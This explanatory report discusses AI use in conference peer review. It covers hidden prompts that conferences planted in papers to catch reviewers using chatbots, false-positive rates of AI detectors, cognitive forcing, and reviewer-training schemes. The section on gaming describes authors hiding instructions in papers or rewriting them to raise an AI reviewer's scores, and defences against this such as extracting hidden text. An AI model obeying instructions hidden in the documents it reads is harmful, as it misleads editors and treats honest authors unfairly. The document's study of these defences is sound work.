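NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential, and for 2026 it barred them from uploading papers to chatbots. It enforced the rule by hiding instructions in the papers, much as ICML did. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers noticed the text and objected. The computer scientist Sören Auer wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but he changed course after finding similar text in a second paper.

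Another reviewer, Sara Atito, argued that the method puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends it as workable and describes "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI reviews. The objections don't show that the method fails to catch people. But mistakes like Auer's are a real drawback, because a reviewer who doesn't learn where the text came from could reject an innocent author's paper.

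A match may also be weaker evidence at NeurIPS than at ICML. An honest reviewer could easily write the telltale phrases quoted by The Transmitter, and Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she had to review. If NeurIPS reused its phrases, it could not assume its risk of error was as tiny as ICML's. The NeurIPS organisers said that discussing the details would make the method less effective, but without those details outsiders cannot check how reliable it is.

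### Why detectors can accuse the wrong people

Detection software does not need marked papers, but it sometimes flags human reviews that a language model has only polished, which some policies allow. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on about 50,000 reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews written before 2018 and had language models polish them or generate new reviews of the same papers. Pangram flagged 98.3% of the fully generated reviews as AI-written and none of the untouched human ones. It also flagged 3.1% of the polished human reviews, and GPTZero, another detector, flagged 3.4% of them.

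To see what this means for a large conference, let *N* be the number of reviews, *p* the share that reviewers polished within the rules, and *e* the share of those that the detector wrongly calls AI-written:

false accusations = N × p × e

NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. Saha and colleagues point out that an error rate of 3% could mean 2,250 false accusations, but only if every reviewer had polished their text. If 40% of reviews were polished, which is only a guess, there would be 930 false accusations (75,000 × 0.40 × 0.031). The table shows how the reliability of an accusation then depends on how many reviews are AI-generated.

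| Share of reviews fully AI-generated | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14,700 | 930 | 6% |
| 5% | 3,700 | 930 | 20% |
| 2% | 1,500 | 930 | 39% |

So if the threat of punishment worked and most offenders stopped, a larger share of the remaining accusations would be false.

The error rate also varies with things a conference can't control, such as which model a reviewer uses. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but 5.5% of those polished by one of the Qwen models. Reviewers can also break the rules by accident. If they attach the paper, set a generous word limit or forget to tell the model to keep the content the same, it sometimes adds new criticisms, and Pangram then flags the review more often.

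These results also cast doubt on Pangram's estimate that AI fully generated 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026. In the experiment, a model expanded human reviewers' main points into reviews, and Pangram classed more than 90% of these as AI-written rather than mixed. The 21% may therefore include reviews whose main criticisms came from people.

A newer detector, MELD, flags an even larger share of polished text. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, it flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished, compared with at most 0.4% of reviews written before 2023. MELD is designed to detect edited as well as generated text, so flagging polished reviews is a mistake only under a policy that allows editing. *Twice-Told Critiques* says that such labels must not be used to support action against an individual reviewer.

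NeurIPS used the AI detector Pangram to help decide which submissions to reject from its 2026 track for position papers, which had to be substantially written by people. It desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and asked authors for evidence in another 123 cases. The organisers tried to limit mistakes by dividing each paper into passages of about 100 words. They rejected 77 papers because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text, and the other 101 because of lower scores combined with further evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. Saha and colleagues think a merely polished paper is unlikely to have so many flagged passages, unless something about the author's style repeatedly misleads the detector.

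Authors asked for evidence had to show drafts from before and after they used AI and explain what had changed. This lets honest authors clear themselves, but only if they kept their drafts. The 178 rejected outright normally had no right of appeal.

### Judging first

Even a perfect detector would not stop reviewers from over-relying on AI that they are allowed to use. One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people recruited online. Some had to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people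 who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later medical experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's answer helps but is not enough. In Xu's dermatology study, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. In Chanda's study, physicians answered first but still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong. With the first answer on record, researchers and the person who wrote it can at least see what the AI changed.

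Requiring reviewers to write down a provisional score and their main concerns adds only a few minutes for those who would have read the paper anyway. It adds much more for those who hoped a chatbot would save them from reading it, because the rule is meant to make them read it. ICLR's 2027 policy requires an original assessment from anyone who writes with AI, but nobody has yet published evidence of its effect.

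A conference can more easily have reviewers write their own reviews first when it supplies the AI review itself. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers that the AI review would become visible only during the author response phase, after the human reviews were due. The AI review also contained no ratings or recommendations. A rating is the number most likely to anchor a reviewer and the least dependable part of an AI review. A list of serious faults can still push a reviewer towards rejection. AAAI had no comparison group, so the benefit of either precaution is unknown, and neither prevents a reviewer from consulting a private chatbot before writing their review.

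### Commenting on the review instead of the paper

AI can also help without judging the paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a tool for reviewers at language-processing conferences. A reviewer can paste in the weaknesses section of a draft review, and REVAS points out comments that are vague, unsupported or hard to act on. A later version also warns about common poor reasons for criticism, such as that a method is too simple. REVAS isn't given the paper and doesn't suggest new criticisms or scores.

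REVAS therefore can't mislead a reviewer about the flood paper by praising its accuracy, but it can't point out the overlapping images either. If a reviewer writes "the evaluation is weak", REVAS might ask for details, and the reviewer would have to go back to the paper to find them.

In a live pilot in March 2026, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviews scored better overall after reviewers edited them, but REVAS did the scoring, reviewers chose whether to use it, and there was no control group. ACL Rolling Review plans to check whether authors complain less about their reviews, which would be better evidence.

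The randomised study at ICLR 2025 provides stronger evidence from live use, but it also found that the tool lost goodwill among reviewers, who resisted comments that seemed to challenge their authority. A tool that comments only on tone and clarity will annoy reviewers less, but will probably catch fewer serious mistakes.

### What the 2026 experiments can test

The NeurIPS experiment randomly assigns volunteers to review unaided, with free use of a language model, or with guided use. It should show more directly whether guidance makes AI assistance safer. Reviewers use the model through a special interface inside OpenReview, the conference's reviewing website. Authors must also consent, and the researchers replace everyone's identity with a random code before analysing the conversations, final reviews and survey answers.

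Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two AI conditions would be evidence about the guidance rather than the kind of reviewer who seeks it. But the area chairs may give higher ratings for length, as area chairs at ICML seem to have done. The published design also doesn't mention planted errors, and without them it will be hard to tell good advice from bad.

The *Call for Main Conference Papers* for EMNLP, a language-processing conference, invited authors to opt in to an AI review that would play no part in whether the conference accepted their paper. To protect confidentiality, the organisers planned to run models on their own computers or use companies that guarantee not to keep the data. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes the accompanying survey as optional and anonymous.

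Letting authors opt in to AI reviews that can't affect decisions is a cautious way to learn whether authors like the reviews. The main drawback is that the study can't measure over-reliance, since no decision depends on the reviews. Authors who are curious about AI are also more likely to opt in, and may rate the reviews more generously than others would.

### Gans's AI baseline

The economist Joshua Gans proposes that editors let reviewers use AI but check what the reviewers add. An editor would have a language model write a report on the paper, then ask a model which comments in each reviewer's report go beyond it. Gans guesses that AI wrote about half of the reviews of his own recent papers. In one set of five reports, the AI detector Pangram classified two as completely AI-generated and a third as AI-generated except for its summary of the paper. He complains that editors ask for a person's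 judgement and unknowingly receive something they could have generated themselves.

The idea is attractive because the editor does not have to work out who wrote a report or punish anyone. Nobody seems to have tested it in live review, but it is technically possible to compare reports by their content, as *Twice-Told Critiques* did for several conferences and journals. In 2026, a third review at ICLR added an average of 6.12 problems to those in the first two, and in 2027 the average was 5.46.

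However, the matching misses some repeated criticisms. When three other models judged which criticisms were the same, the first model had found only 78.4% of the matches that most of them agreed on, so a reviewer who repeated the AI's points would sometimes get credit for originality. The baseline also depends on which model generates it. Different models produce different criticisms, so a report copied from another company's chatbot could appear to add a lot.

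A new comment isn't necessarily a good one, either. A specialist who reads the flood paper closely and independently finds the same overlap as the AI has confirmed the most important problem, but would appear to add nothing. Another reviewer could score well by inventing an objection nobody else had raised. Editors would have to treat the comparison as a reason to read the reports more closely. They might also anchor on the AI report, so writing down their own view first would help them too.

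### Keeping reviewers in practice

Safeguards against loss of skill are mostly untested in peer review. The simplest is for reviewers to do some reviews without AI. A conference could ask for one unaided review out of every four, and the reviewer would lose the time AI would have saved on that paper. But ICML's experience suggests that many reviewers would use AI anyway. Occasional practice also may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the months when their detection rate fell, although it is unclear whether they had lost any skill.

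Supervised co-reviewing teaches beginners more directly. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* lets senior authors rely on secondary reviewers and mentor them. It also bars reviewers from submitting papers in the next cycle if a conference judges them highly irresponsible, which gives the senior author some reason to check the secondary reviewer's work. The policy does not ensure that senior authors mentor anyone, though, and many junior researchers have written reports that their supervisor never edited with them. Few experts have time to teach a course as intensive as the one in Berlin.

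Test papers with planted errors would show whether reviewers still find flaws unaided, but they would add to reviewers' workload. ICLR 2026 had 18,054 reviewers and 76,139 reviews, so giving each reviewer one test paper would have added 24% more reviews. Testing a random tenth of reviewers would have added only 2.4%. That would be enough to track reviewers' average performance from year to year, but most reviewers would get no feedback on their own mistakes. Conferences could also train the reviewers they test by showing them afterwards which errors they missed.

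### Defences against gaming

Hidden instructions are the easiest kind of gaming to block. Software can compare the text a person sees with the text it extracts from the file, then either remove any hidden text or show it to an editor. Some hidden text is legitimate, such as the searchable layer behind a scanned page or a description of a figure for blind readers, so someone should check it before accusing the author. Telling the model to ignore recommendations inside the paper takes less work, but Tomazini and colleagues found it unreliable.

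None of this works against rewriting, because the visible and extracted text are identical and the paper contains no command to the model. Each sentence could have come from an honest author trying to be clear. The editor usually sees only the finished version and has no original to compare it with. A detector might show that a model had edited the prose, but many conferences allow that, and honest authors do it too. The rewriting is gaming because of how the author chose among the versions, and the file doesn't record that choice. Baumann and colleagues note that authors can rewrite for an AI reviewer without breaking any current conference policy, even if they disclose that AI improved their writing.

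Testing the AI reviewer makes more sense than demanding drafts from every author. NeurIPS demanded drafts from 123 authors, but extending that to all of them would burden everyone and still not reveal what an author had tried privately. Baumann and colleagues argue that before anyone deploys an AI reviewer, it should at least preserve the diversity of reviews and resist attempts to raise its scores without improving the science. They stress that passing both tests would not be sufficient, because a conference would still have to decide who is accountable when the system makes a mistake.

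For the second test, organisers could repeat the rewriting experiments and have human experts also score the original and rewritten papers. A single rewrite cost 25 cents per paper in Baumann's experiment, so 1,000 rewrites would cost about $250. The experts would be far more expensive, but without them, a higher score that a paper earned by being clearer would look like a weakness in the system. Wang and colleagues warn that a one-off test can overestimate reliability once authors start adapting to the system, so organisers would have to repeat it, especially after changing the model.

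Choosing among several AI reviewers at random would make it harder for authors to game the review. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, however, papers kept more than half of their average gain when a different model reviewed them. Some models also give much higher scores than others, so the organisers would have to put the scores on a common scale. Otherwise, authors' chances would depend on which model reviewed their paper.

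The most robust defence is to examine what better wording cannot change, such as the code and data. A program can rerun an analysis and compare the result with the number in the paper. This catches invented results and honest slips, but it can miss a flawed design. Rerunning the flood researchers' code on their images would give 94% again. To find the problem, the reviewer or an AI agent would have to compare the dates and locations of the training and test images. Such checks take computing time and expertise, and some authors can't share their data because it is private or belongs to a company. These checks are also still largely a proposal for ordinary conference reviewing.

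### A ban, limited permission or open use?

Researchers disagree about which rule reviewers should follow. Before ICML 2026, 16.2% of reviewers who gave a preference wanted the ban, 33.9% wanted limited permission, and the rest would accept either. The trial found almost no difference in scores or decisions between the two rules, so the disagreement is mainly about enforcement, confidentiality and what people think reviewers owe authors.

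Supporters of a ban say that authors deserve a reader who has formed an independent opinion, and that sharing a confidential paper with a company betrays their trust. Some respondents to the ICML survey also called permitted uses a "slippery slope" towards letting a model write the whole review. A ban is simpler to explain than a list of allowed tasks, and reviewers who obey it get regular practice without AI. But many don't obey it, and critics say that an unenforceable ban punishes honest reviewers, who give up a useful tool while others use it secretly.

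Limited permission comes closest to what most respondents want. They broadly supported using AI to polish text and understand papers, but were more cautious about letting it assess strengths, weaknesses or originality. Limited permission also helps reviewers who find it hard to write in English. However, organisers can't tell whether a reviewer used AI only for polishing or also for judging the paper. More than a third of surveyed reviewers under ICML's permissive policy admitted using AI in a prohibited way, and Saha and colleagues conclude that organisers cannot enforce the boundary with current detectors. They consider a complete ban easier to enforce, although the detector Pangram would have missed about three quarters of the AI-polished reviews under such a ban.

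The third approach is to allow AI and hold reviewers responsible for the result. In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose their use of AI and held them responsible for any false claims it produced. Supporters argue that a bad review does the same damage whoever wrote it, so conferences should judge the review instead of policing how it was written. Some ICML respondents suggested banning poor reviewers for several years. Others wanted conferences to provide an approved model that records its conversations, which would make disclosure depend less on honesty but would also make reviewers feel watched.

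Opinion on official AI reviews is similarly divided. In the ICML survey, 53.9% supported some kind of pilot and 29.9% opposed fully automated reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite another survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. The questions differed. ICML asked about a clearly labelled experiment alongside human reviews, and people may well accept a trial of something they would not want permanently.

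Open use works best against mistakes that are visible in the review, such as an invented reference or a complaint that the paper lacks a comparison it actually contains. It is much weaker against omissions. If a reviewer never mentions the overlapping images in the flood paper, the organisers will probably not know that the images overlap, let alone whether a chatbot was the reason for the omission.
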